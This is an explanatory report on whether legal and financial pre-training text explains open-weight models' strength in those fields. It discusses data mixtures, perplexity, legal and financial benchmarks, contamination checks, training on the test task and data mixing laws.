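# Does pre-training on legal or financial text explain a model's strength in those fields, and what can be known when the training data are undisclosed?

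## Pre-training text, domain tasks and open-weight models

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by predicting which words are likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing writing, called the pre-training corpus. Several models that anyone can download do well on legal and financial tasks. The usual explanation is that their corpora contained a lot of domain text, meaning judgments, statutes and contracts for law, and company filings, earnings calls and market news for finance. This is plausible, but outsiders can seldom check it because developers rarely publish enough about the corpus.

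The opposite belief, that general corpora often lack legal knowledge, is just as common. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, holds this view and says that a legal model therefore typically needs further training on legal text. If general corpora do contain too little law, a general model that does well at law must owe some of its success to something else.

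### How a model learns from text

Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the corpus contains this line from a lease: "The tenant shall give the landlord sixty days' written notice." After "written", the model might give "notice" a probability of 60% and spread the rest over "warning", "consent" and thousands of other tokens. The training procedure checks which token follows and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that "notice" would get a slightly higher probability next time. It then repeats this at the next position. The sentence isn't labeled as legal text, so whatever the model learns about leases comes from predicting the next token.

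How much law it meets depends on the data mixture, the proportions in which different sources make up the training tokens. Most developers keep theirs private. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the full mixture for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the training mix | Share of the mix |
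|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| Papers with LaTeX source | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

The team deliberately changed the mixture, dropping almost half of the web text and repeating the code about three times. To choose the proportions, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to a set of test questions, and used the results to search for the mixture predicted to perform best. They gave priority to questions about science, medicine, mathematics and code. The table has no row for law or finance. Any judgments or filings in the corpus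 came from the web pages and PDFs, so even a complete list of sources does not show how much of the text is legal or financial.

In continued pre-training, developers train an existing model on new text, using the same next-token prediction task. They often call a late stage of this kind mid-training, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as a phase between pre-training and post-training. In Olmo 3, mid-training covers 100 billion tokens, after up to 5.9 trillion in pre-training. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) describes continued pre-training for legal work on 200 gigabytes of text, of which 20% was Chinese legal material and 80% was general text included to preserve the model's other abilities. The model still has to predict "notice" in the lease sentence, but legal sentences now make up a fifth of the text, whereas they might be a tiny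 share of a general corpus.

Post-training instead trains the model on instructions, on human or machine preferences between answers, or on tasks that earn a reward. The lease sentence can be used to write such a task. *Autodata* (2026) describes one way to do this with AI agents. One agent decides whether a legal document is suitable and what to extract. A second treats the document as a source of law and writes a realistic question in a client's voice, with a weighted list of points that a good answer must contain. A third checks how models did on the question and either accepts it or sends it back for improvement. From the lease, they might write "I want to move out next month, do I still owe rent?", with credit for finding the sixty-day period and for saying that notice must be in writing. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that earn this credit.

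This last stage can raise a legal score substantially by itself. *Autodata* reports that it raised the score of a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters from 0.329 to 0.482 on the legal part of PRBench, a set of professional questions with scoring rubrics. A 397-billion-parameter model from the same family, which had no such training, scored 0.446. The smaller model also scored higher than the larger one when a different model did the grading. Its pre-training corpus was the same before and after, so none of the gain can be credited to pre-training on law.

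### Loss, perplexity and legal skill

Developers track next-token training by its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text held out from training. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

A model that gave "notice" a probability of 0.6 incurs 0.51 at that position; one that gave it 0.05 incurs 3.00. Lower is better.

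Papers often report perplexity instead, which is $e^L$. *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes continued pre-training of a small Qwen3 model on Turkish legal text, which cut its loss on such text from about 2.22 to 1.66. Its perplexity therefore fell from about 9.2 to 5.2, roughly the difference between an even choice among nine tokens and one among five. A third unit, bits per byte, uses base-2 logarithms and divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which allows comparisons between models that split text into tokens differently.

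A model's loss depends on the kind of text it is measured on. In *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025), continued pre-training on up to 400 million tokens of filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lowered two models' loss on filings but left their loss on general text unchanged.

A lower loss on legal text does not necessarily mean better legal work, partly because loss is an average over every token and most tokens in a contract are routine. A model can lower its loss by becoming excellent at predicting "the tenant shall give the landlord" while remaining unsure whether "sixty" or "thirty" comes next, although the client's problem depends on that number.

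The experimental results are mixed, but they conflict less than they first seem to. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes and several ways of expanding the training data, and found that results on general benchmarks followed a single curve determined by loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on the same regularity but add a condition from earlier work, that models with equal perplexity have equal capabilities as long as the pre-training data stay fixed. A comparison between a model trained on a lot of legal text and one trained on little does not meet that condition, because the pre-training data differ.

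There are also direct counterexamples, though none is decisive. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), models with lower pre-training loss generally reasoned better after fine-tuning, but some did worse. In *Mecellem Models*, one version of a model for searching legal documents had a lower loss than its predecessor but also a lower legal retrieval score (41.89 against 47.52). That model learned by filling in blanked-out words, which is related to next-token prediction but not the same, so the result applies only loosely to models that predict the next token. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025), which followed a model through continued pre-training on a series of academic subjects, calls perplexity an "uncalibrated and often misleading proxy" for what a model knows.

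More legal text can make a model worse at noticing that a linked provision is missing, a skill lawyers need. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions on Korean fire-safety rules, each of which depends on two linked provisions. For example, one provision might limit the openings in a wall based on "floor area", which another statute defines. When the researchers withheld the second provision, the correct response was that the question could not be answered from the information given. Continued pre-training on legal text made two Qwen3 models more accurate when they had both provisions or neither, but less accurate when only the second was missing, because they more often answered anyway.

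### What counts as a legal or financial task

Whether pre-training on domain text helps must depend partly on the task, and legal work includes several kinds. The simplest is recalling a rule, such as the time limit for a claim, with no documents in the prompt. Pre-training on legal text should matter most here, because the answer has to come from the model's parameters. Classifying clauses requires less recall, because the contract is in the prompt and the model has to recognise that a paragraph is, say, a limit on liability. *PLawBench* (2026) has three groups of tasks that are closer to a lawyer's daily work: advising a member of the public, analysing a case and drafting a document.

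Financial tasks depend more on reading and arithmetic. According to *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026), work on company filings requires finding facts in long documents, reasoning with numbers, extracting and analysing tables, and keeping track of dates. In *Finance Agent Benchmark*, Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu (2025) drew up nine types of task with people from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms. An easy task is to find Salesforce's revenue for a single quarter, a medium one is to work out by what percentage Lam Research beat or missed its own revenue forecasts, and a hard one is to calculate how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions, given its cash and a stated limit on borrowing. The experts concentrated on documents from 2024 onwards, which could not have been in the training data of most models then available, so those models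 would have had to look them up however well they recalled older filings.

In the longest tasks, models do the research themselves, using tools. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models released between February and June 2026 on 413 questions about US law written by practising attorneys. The models could search the web and a case-law database and read what they found. An answer counted only if it met every criterion and its citations passed a check. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, met this standard on 42.9% of questions, and GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, met it on 31.2%. Without tools and with a single attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 fell to 8.7% and GLM-5.2 to 3.4%.

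Drozdov and colleagues infer that the strongest models owe their advantage to finding and reading authorities rather than to memorised law. That seems right for fully correct answers. But GLM-5.2 still earned half of the available partial credit without tools, so its parameters contain a good deal of law. A model may also have learned from legal text where to look and what to look for. The result therefore counts against the idea that such models simply remember the answers, but doesn't rule out other versions of the domain-text explanation.

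*Investor's Last Exam* (2026) reports a comparable figure for finance, on much thinner evidence. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash, with research tools, got 44.4% of the tasks in a newer version of the finance benchmark fully right. There were only 27 tasks, and the same model graded the answers.

### Open weights and open data

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, whether or not the developer publishes the training data. A fully open model comes with its weights, training code and training data, or enough information to rebuild the data. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, names Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM among the open-weight families. He lists Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Hugging Face's SmolLM and Marin as released with weights, data and code. Nvidia's Nemotron falls in between because the company releases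 much, but not all, of the data. The Swiss AI Initiative, a public project, also documents the data, code and methods behind *Apertus*, which it updated to version 1.5 in 2026. The newest fully open models are five small ones in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026), released with 1,707 snapshots taken during training.

"Open source" is a less reliable label. Lambert uses it for models with public data. The Open Source Initiative's definition, adopted in October 2024, is looser. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, it requires information detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none met even this requirement.

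Someone who chooses an open-weight model can run it, test it and train it further, but the weights don't include a list of the training data. A fully open model comes with its corpus, so an investigator can search for a particular judgment or count the filings. However, most fully open models are small, and the open-weight models near the top of *Legal Research Bench*, including GLM-5.2, do not come with their corpora.

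A developer can disclose the provenance of its training data without publishing the data itself. Provenance is the record of where the text came from, how the developer selected and processed it, and under what rights. Olmo 3 is again a useful example. Ettinger and colleagues state that their web pages come from 104 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, up to the end of 2024. They began with 252.6 billion documents, which filtering reduced to 38.8 billion and the removal of duplicates to 9.7 billion. Their own crawler collected the PDFs, obeyed websites' instructions to crawlers and did not bypass paywalls. A law firm could infer from this record, without opening the corpus, that the web pages do not include statutes from 2025 and that the PDFs are unlikely to include judgments behind a subscription database.

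Most open-weight models come without a record of that quality, which leaves a prospective user with two questions. The first is whether domain text explains the model's strength in law or finance, or whether the model would have done about as well without that text. The second is what a user can still learn, when the developer has not described the corpus, about what text it contains and how the model will handle a new contract or filing.

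## Separating domain text from other causes of a high score

Crediting a model's legal score to legal pre-training implies that the model would have scored lower without it. Testing this directly would require a second model, which nobody has built, with the same size, number of training tokens and post-training, but with other text in place of every judgment, statute and contract in the corpus. If the original scored 70% on a legal test, the legal text would account for ten points if the second model scored 60%, but only one point if it scored 69%, however much legal text the original corpus contained.

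The result also depends on what replaces the legal text in the twin's training data. Judgments are long, edited and full of explicit reasoning. If forum posts and product listings replace them, the twin might do worse at almost everything, including law, and the gap would partly reflect the quality of the writing. Using textbooks and scientific papers instead would be a fairer test of whether legal text in particular matters.

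Developers are unlikely to retrain a large commercial model to test whether domain text raised its score, so researchers look for a matched comparison between two models that are as similar as possible except for the domain text they were trained on. Any other difference between the two could also explain the higher score.

### Rival explanations

The most obvious other causes of a high score are a model's size and the total amount of its training data. In *EURO-5K*, Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues (2026) trained several models to find sentences in EU legislation that oblige someone to report to an authority. They scored the models by F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. Saul-7B, which is Mistral-7B after continued pre-training on 30 billion tokens of legal text, scored 0.869. Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, scored 0.891. Llama has more parameters, but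 its architecture and training corpus are also different, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference led to its higher score.

Cleaner training text in general is harder to rule out as a cause of a high score. Filtering web pages more strictly may produce a model that is better at reasoning and following long sentences, and such a model will probably do better on contracts even if the corpus contains no more legal text than before.

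Post-training can greatly change a legal score even when the pre-training corpus stays the same, as it did in *Autodata*. Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, tried this on a much larger model, the open-weight Kimi K3. Its *Tenet Research Preview* describes reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated client matters, each with a short request from a partner, a folder of documents and a marking rubric. On held-out tasks from Harvey's own benchmark, the trained model completed almost twice as many as the original, a gain of nine percentage points. On the hard part of PRBench, the set of professional questions that *Autodata* also used, its score rose only from 36.0% to 36.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The training seems to have taught the model much more about carrying out legal assignments than about the law itself.

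A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that supplies its tools and instructions and determines when it has finished. On the corporate-law part of the APEX Agents benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 58.8% in the harness of Mercor, which owns the benchmark, and 67.5% in Harvey's. Switching from Mercor's harness to Harvey's also raised Claude Fable 5's score but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's. Harvey compared its own model, run in its own harness, with the scores Mercor had published, so the harness could account for up to 8.7 points of that model's lead over Kimi K3 on the benchmark.

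Even the phrasing of an answer can affect a model's score. The standard grader for LegalBench, an older set of legal tests, requires an exact match on many tasks. A model that correctly classifies a trademark gets no credit if it writes "the mark is fanciful" instead of "fanciful".

The last alternative explanation for a high score is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Its effect is hard to separate from that of domain text because a corpus with a lot of legal text may well contain more legal test questions too.

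### What each comparison holds fixed

The best design trains two models from scratch, one on a corpus with domain text and one on a corpus where other text replaces it. Researchers can then control almost everything else, but doing so requires matching how the text is processed. According to *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models predict text from many sources, two runs on the same corpus use the same training examples in the same order only if they share a random seed, a way of splitting text into tokens and a maximum example length. This is because software joins documents end to end and cuts them into examples of that maximum length.

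The two corpora must also contain the same number of tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares ways of selecting pre-training documents and keeps the same share of tokens with each, 10% by default, rather than the same share of documents. This precaution is essential in law because one judgment can be as long as a hundred web pages.

Training from scratch is expensive, so researchers often have to use small models and hope that the result carries over to large ones. Continued pre-training with a control is cheaper. Researchers train one copy of a base model on, say, 20 billion tokens of company filings and another on 20 billion tokens of general text, with the same settings. The copies share their size, architecture and original corpus, and the control copy shows how much the score would have changed from extra training alone. But this design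 measures only what *more* domain text adds. If the original corpus already included most of the published judgments in English, training on more legal text might add little, even though the legal text in that corpus could have been essential to the model's strength in law.

Many published comparisons leave out the control copy and compare a specialised model only with its base. Koniaris and colleagues found almost no difference between one such pair, Saul and Mistral (0.869 against 0.866). Saul was trained on 30 billion more tokens than Mistral, which should, if anything, have raised its score. The null result is therefore more informative than a large gain would have been, though it covers a single task in which the relevant sentence is always in the prompt.

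Some product names suggest the same comparison, with even less information about training. On *LegalBench* (2026), a leaderboard run by the model-evaluation company Vals AI, GLM Legal scored 86.23%, ahead of GLM 5.3 (84.84%) and GLM 5.3 Flash (83.93%). On Vals AI's Legal Research Bench, where models search for authorities with tools, GLM Legal scored 41.83%, behind GLM 5.3 Flash (45.19%) and GLM 5.3 (49.04%). Vals AI doesn't state on either leaderboard which model GLM Legal came from or how its developer trained it, so the differences could come from legal pre-training, legal post-training or model size. They may also be partly noise. Every score on the Legal Research Bench leaderboard is a multiple of 1/208, which suggests that the test has 208 questions and that GLM Legal trails GLM 5.3 Flash by only seven questions.

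Ling 3.0 Flash Fin, apparently a finance version of Ling 3.0 Flash, scored 11 points lower than Ling 3.0 Flash on LegalBench but higher on Legal Research Bench, at 15.38% against 0.00%. Ling 3.0 Flash got almost 80% of LegalBench right, so it presumably knows some law, and its zero on Legal Research Bench probably comes from trouble with the tools.

The weakest design compares unrelated models, such as one whose developer mentions legal data and a lower-scoring one whose developer doesn't. The models also differ in size, corpus, post-training and release date, and even their ranking can depend on the test. GPT 4.1 beat the newer GPT 5.5 by 69.88% to 66.24% on Vals AI's *CaseLaw* (2026), a set of questions about Canadian judgments, but lost by 83.10% to 86.52% on LegalBench.

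### Using general scores as a check

When two models differ in more than their domain text, a general test can help to separate the causes. The scores in this example are invented:

| | Legal test | General test |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-trained model | 68 | 61 |
| Control model | 60 | 58 |
| Gap | 8 | 3 |

The domain-trained model leads by 8 points on law. It also leads by 3 points on the general test, where legal text should help little, so it is probably a somewhat better model for some other reason, such as cleaner web pages or longer training. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts that general advantage:

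$$(68 - 60) - (61 - 58) = 8 - 3 = 5$$

On this estimate, the legal text added 5 points. The calculation assumes that the unknown advantage is worth as many points on the legal test as on the general one, which may be false if, for example, scores on one test are already close to the maximum. The 5 points would also include the effects of anything else that raises or lowers only the legal score, such as legal post-training or leaked legal questions.

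The method overstates the effect of domain training when specialisation damages a model's general ability. If the domain-trained model had scored 53 on the general test, the general gap would be −5 and the estimate would rise to 13, although the lead in law would still be 8. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports an extreme case, a small Qwen3 model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the biology of ageing. Fine-tuning raised its score on a test in that field from 21.7% to 63.1% but cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.0% to 6.6%. Subtracting the second change from the first gives an effect of 104.8 points on a test with a maximum of 100.

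The subtraction is useful when the control is poor and the domain-trained model is better at all kinds of tasks. If researchers have a proper control copy trained on an equal number of tokens, the 8-point gap is enough to answer the question, and it is better to report the general scores next to it. Even a clean gap needs careful interpretation. *What Does a Harness Repair?* treats the 41-point gain as the effect of the whole fine-tuning, consistent with practice on the same task formats, and not as evidence of general knowledge about ageing.

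### The main benchmarks and current scores

A score can only support the domain-text explanation if the benchmark tests something that domain text could teach. The main legal and financial benchmarks differ a lot in this respect.

LegalBench consists of 162 short tasks with more than 200,000 examples, all public. The tasks cover spotting legal issues, recalling rules, predicting outcomes, applying rules, interpreting text and recognising the function of a legal argument. Vals AI reports results for 151 models, and the top 50 score within five percentage points of each other. LegalBench can still identify a weak model, but it does little to explain why one strong model beats another.

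CaseLaw v2 tests how well models read long Canadian judgments they are given. They must find the relevant precedent, quote the passage that defines a term, or combine several decisions. The questions are private, and Vals AI stopped running the benchmark on new models after May 2026 because it considered scores saturated. Legal Research Bench, which is also mostly private, requires models to find the authorities themselves.

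Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark comes closest to an associate's daily work. A model receives a folder of documents and must produce a memo, a marked-up contract or a spreadsheet. Harvey published more than 1,200 tasks and kept others private. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results on 120 of the private tasks. The models tested had no internet access, and two other models judged their work. A model gets credit for a task only if its work meets every criterion in the task's rubric.

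Scale AI's *PRBench* is entirely public. It contains 1,100 conversations and 19,356 marking criteria, all written by experts in law and finance. Scale Labs lists Muse Spark 1.3 first in both law (61.56) and finance (59.54).

The Finance Agent benchmark on company filings, described in the previous section, now has a second version, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, with 927 questions. Only 27 are public, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a guide from a company that sells financial research software. The table uses scores on the previous version from Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) and adds scores from Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026), a private test on long credit agreements. The table's last column shows Kimi K3 where the leaderboard includes it and another open-weight model where it doesn't.

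| Benchmark and date of scores in 2026 | Questions | Best model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, 13 October | Public | Claude Fable 5, 88.56% | Kimi K3, 86.21% |
| CaseLaw v2, 4 May | Private | Grok 4.3, 79.31% | Kimi K2 Thinking, 65.70% |
| Legal Research Bench, 5 November | Mostly private | Gemini 4 Carbon, 55.77% | Kimi K3, 46.15% |
| Legal Agent Benchmark, 19 November | Hidden set | Gemini 4 Argon, 27.08% | Kimi K3, 12.92% |
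| Finance Agent v1.1, 4 June | Mostly private | Claude Opus 4.7, 64.37% | DeepSeek V4, 60.39% |
| CorpFin v2, 12 August | Private | Claude Opus 5, 73.19% | Kimi K3, 71.56% |

Kimi K3 is almost level with the leader on short legal tasks and on credit agreements, but it is about ten points behind in legal research and finishes fewer than half as many of Harvey's tasks as the leader. An explanation of why an open-weight model is "strong in law" therefore has to specify which of these results it covers. Harvey's training roughly doubled Kimi K3's success on Harvey's own benchmark without any new pre-training, so a high score on that benchmark is poor evidence about the pre-training data. A test of recall without tools would be better evidence.

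The strict marking also exaggerates differences. On Harvey's benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria and finished 27.1% of tasks, while GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% and finished 16.3%. A small improvement from any cause, including a better harness, can therefore look like a large difference in legal skill. Claude Fable 5.2 finished only 5.00% of tasks, but a shortage of legal text is very unlikely to be the reason, because its predecessor, Fable 5.1, came second on LegalBench and tied for second on Legal Research Bench.

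### Testing for contamination

In law, contamination can be hard to tell apart from learning because both would raise the same score. A model that recalls a time limit from a statute in its corpus has learned law from legal text, as the domain-text explanation predicts. But if the corpus contains the test question and its answer, a correct response is weak evidence of how the model will do on other questions.

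The most direct check is to search the training data for the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning in different words. The comparison left out the reference answers, so it could find a copied question but would probably miss a document that contained only the answer.

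Simpler searches that match strings of words miss more overlap. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites earlier work showing that they miss paraphrased test questions and training data derived from a benchmark but not copied from it. Outsiders can't search the training corpus of most open-weight models because they don't have it, and developers seldom report the overlap themselves, as *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) urges them to do.

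A second approach is to test a model on questions newer than the model, which it cannot have memorised. This requires no access to the training corpus. Vals AI built CaseLaw v2 this way, from court decisions later than the models' training cutoffs. But the company was already running the benchmark in November 2025 and was still adding models in May 2026, so some of the later models may have been trained on the decisions. An outsider can't be sure if the developer doesn't disclose when its training data end. In finance, the same problem produces look-ahead bias, where a model "predicts" past events that were described in its training data.

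Models scored almost 90% on the first version of CaseLaw, and none reached 80% on the second. This drop can't be used to measure contamination, because Vals AI made the new questions harder as well as newer.

Rewording is the third common test. In the lease from the previous section, a tester could change the notice period from sixty days to forty-five and ask again. A model that still answers "sixty" is probably reciting. The test works less well when the correct answer has to stay the same, because a model that memorised the answer to a question about a limitation period may recognise the reworded question. A lower score on the reworded version is also ambiguous, since the new wording may be harder to follow.

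Hidden test sets make copying harder but become less reliable with repeated use. A developer that submits many versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best gradually fits the model to the hidden questions without seeing any of them. *BAITBENCH* counts this as a form of contamination.

### Training on the test task

A developer can also prepare a model for a type of test without using any of the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It includes adding question-and-answer data to the pre-training corpus, rewriting documents to look like exam questions, and choosing the data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores. They argue that this makes scores misleading when some models have had more of this training than others, though they don't regard it as cheating.

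They tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They divided the models at November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices, and fitted this equation:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

$A$ is accuracy and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. $C$ is the computation used in pre-training, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and $c_e$ is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, $\alpha$ is the slope and $\epsilon$ is noise. The number of interest is $\theta$, the lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

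Fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing corrects for differences in how much they had already trained on similar tasks. Researchers did this with 56 models, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead over the older ones shrank to 0.5 points on both tests, which was not statistically significant. The fine-tuning helped older models a lot and newer ones little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already trained on similar tasks.

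The researchers then deliberately recreated the gap by fine-tuning only the older models and comparing them with untouched copies. The fine-tuned models led by 8.6 and 22.3 points. When the researchers gave both groups the same fine-tuning, the leads fell to 0.6 points.

Another experiment changed the format of the tests to check whether memorised questions had caused the original gap. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are normally scored by which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had almost no advantage over older ones when scored this way, but they led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag when the same questions were presented as multiple-choice items with lettered options. MMLU is normally multiple-choice, and switching it to the continuation format reduced the newer models' lead from 6.8 points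 to 0.8. Because the gap changed with the format while the questions stayed the same, memorised questions are unlikely to explain it.

Training on similar tasks is a serious rival explanation for a high score on a legal benchmark. Many LegalBench tasks ask for one label from a short list, and a model trained to choose labels should do better on them even if it has learned no more law. Comparisons between model families have the same problem. Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on the same task data, all three scored about the same for a given amount of pre-training compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* selects pre-training documents that resemble benchmark questions, which could have a similar effect. A corpus chosen this way might contain more legal text and also more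 text that looks like a legal exam.

If the correction fine-tunes both models on legal questions, it teaches them some law, which could hide a real difference in what they had learned before. Training on the multiple-choice practice questions for MMLU also removed most of the gap on ARC and HellaSwag, which suggests that practice material needs to match a test's format more than its content. An investigator could therefore train both models on non-legal questions in the format of the legal test. If one model still scored higher, its lead would be better evidence of legal knowledge.

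*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extends the correction to 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, with every model fine-tuned separately for each benchmark before testing. The correction raised the average agreement between the benchmarks' model rankings from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in the corrected scores, so models' particular strengths in single subjects could explain only a limited share of it.

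None of the 24 benchmarks covers law or finance, but two are medical. After the correction, the rankings on these two agreed with each other at 0.80 and with rankings in other subjects at 0.72 to 0.81. Non-medical tests therefore predicted a model's rank on a medical test about as well as the other medical test did. But all the models came from general-purpose families, so this doesn't show what training on a large amount of medical text would do.

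Zhang and colleagues also found that a base model's perplexity before fine-tuning predicted its scores afterwards, even across model families. Perplexity had seemed a poor predictor when models had different pre-training data, perhaps partly because some models had more practice with the tests than others.

The choice of practice material is a weak point of the method. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. They first train the model on that question with reinforcement learning. The model then answers each test question many times and is rewarded when an answer matches its most common one,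 so it adapts to the task without access to the test solutions.

They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. The fine-tuned versions had led the base model by 27 points on average, and almost all of that lead disappeared. A version trained on the outputs of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent advantage, so the procedure doesn't erase every difference. It would not remove contamination, because if the base model had memorised some of the answers, rewarding its most common answer would make it more likely to give them.

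Wang and Heckel also tested models on a benchmark of clinical decisions, which is closer to professional work. Base models did poorly at first, but were about as accurate as doctors after the same procedure. Comparing a specialised model with an unprepared base model would have made knowledge that the base model already had look like an effect of medical training.

*EURO-5K* comes close to this kind of test for law, because every fine-tuned model was trained on the same task examples. With the full set of examples, Saul and Mistral scored about the same. With only ten, Saul reached almost half of its final score while the general models did poorly, but its advantage was gone by about 2,000. For that task, legal pre-training mostly reduced the number of labelled examples needed. The legal text in a model's corpus should matter much less to a firm that has a few thousand labelled examples than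 to one that plans to use the model without fine-tuning.

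## How the share of domain text changes a model

If legal text makes a model better at law, it should be possible to estimate how much a given amount of text helps. Developers want this estimate because, in a training run of fixed length, every token of legal text replaces a token of something else, such as code or web text. Training a large model on every candidate mixture would cost too much, so researchers fit an equation to the results of small trial models, like those behind Olmo 3, and use it to predict the large run. They call these equations data mixing laws.

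### Fitting a curve to small models

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, began with only two kinds of text, code from GitHub and ordinary web pages. They trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on five mixtures, from 25% code to 75%, and measured the loss on held-out text of each kind. The loss on a domain fell along an exponential curve as that domain's share rose:

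$$L = c + k\,e^{t r}$$

Here $r$ is the domain's share of the training tokens, $c$ is the part of the loss that the mixture doesn't affect, and $k$ is the part it can change. The negative number $t$ sets how quickly that changeable part falls as $r$ increases.

Suppose that for legal text $c = 1.8$, $k = 0.9$ and $t = -8$. These constants are invented, but the shape of the curve is the one that Ye and colleagues found:

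| Share of legal text | Predicted loss on legal text | Average fall per extra percentage point since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.70 | |
| 1% | 2.63 | 0.069 |
| 5% | 2.40 | 0.057 |
| 20% | 1.98 | 0.028 |
| 40% | 1.84 | 0.007 |

Each percentage point of legal text added to the training data improves a model less than the one before. A point added near zero improves it about ten times as much as a point added between 20% and 40%.

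The top row corresponds to the imaginary twin from the previous section, the model trained with no legal text. Its loss is higher but finite. Ye and colleagues chose an exponential over the power laws usual in this field because a power law would give an infinite loss at a share of zero, whereas real models can predict text in a domain fairly well from what they learned elsewhere. The constants $c$ and $k$ therefore matter a lot to the domain-text explanation. If $k$ is small for law, leaving out legal text raises the loss only slightly. The two-domain experiment doesn't show what happens at very small shares, though, because its smallest share was 25%.

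For more than two kinds of text, the loss on domain $i$ depends on the shares of all of them:

$$L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij} r_j\Big)$$

A negative $t_{ij}$ means that text from domain $j$ helps the model predict domain $i$. Ye and colleagues fitted this equation to 24 mixtures of code, books and web pages, and it predicted the losses for eight other mixtures with average errors between 0.007 and 0.037. When they fitted it to five broad groups of text, most effects of one group on another were close to zero, so the loss on a group depended mainly on the amount of text from that group. But dialogue helped with internet text, and code and mathematics made prose slightly harder to predict.

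The pattern agrees with the earlier study of SEC filings, where extra filings changed only the loss on filings, although none of the five groups consisted only of legal or financial text. This supports one part of the domain-text explanation, since other kinds of writing seem to be a poor substitute for more legal text when training a model to predict legal text.

### Predicting the large run

A curve fitted to small models is useful only if it also holds for large ones. Ye and colleagues trained models of four sizes, up to 410 million parameters, on 20 data mixtures for 30 billion tokens each. For every mixture, they used ordinary scaling curves to estimate the loss of a larger model trained for longer. They then fitted the mixing law to these estimates and searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. A model with a billion parameters trained on the chosen mixture of RedPajama,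 an open corpus, needed 73% of the training steps to reach the default mixture's final loss.

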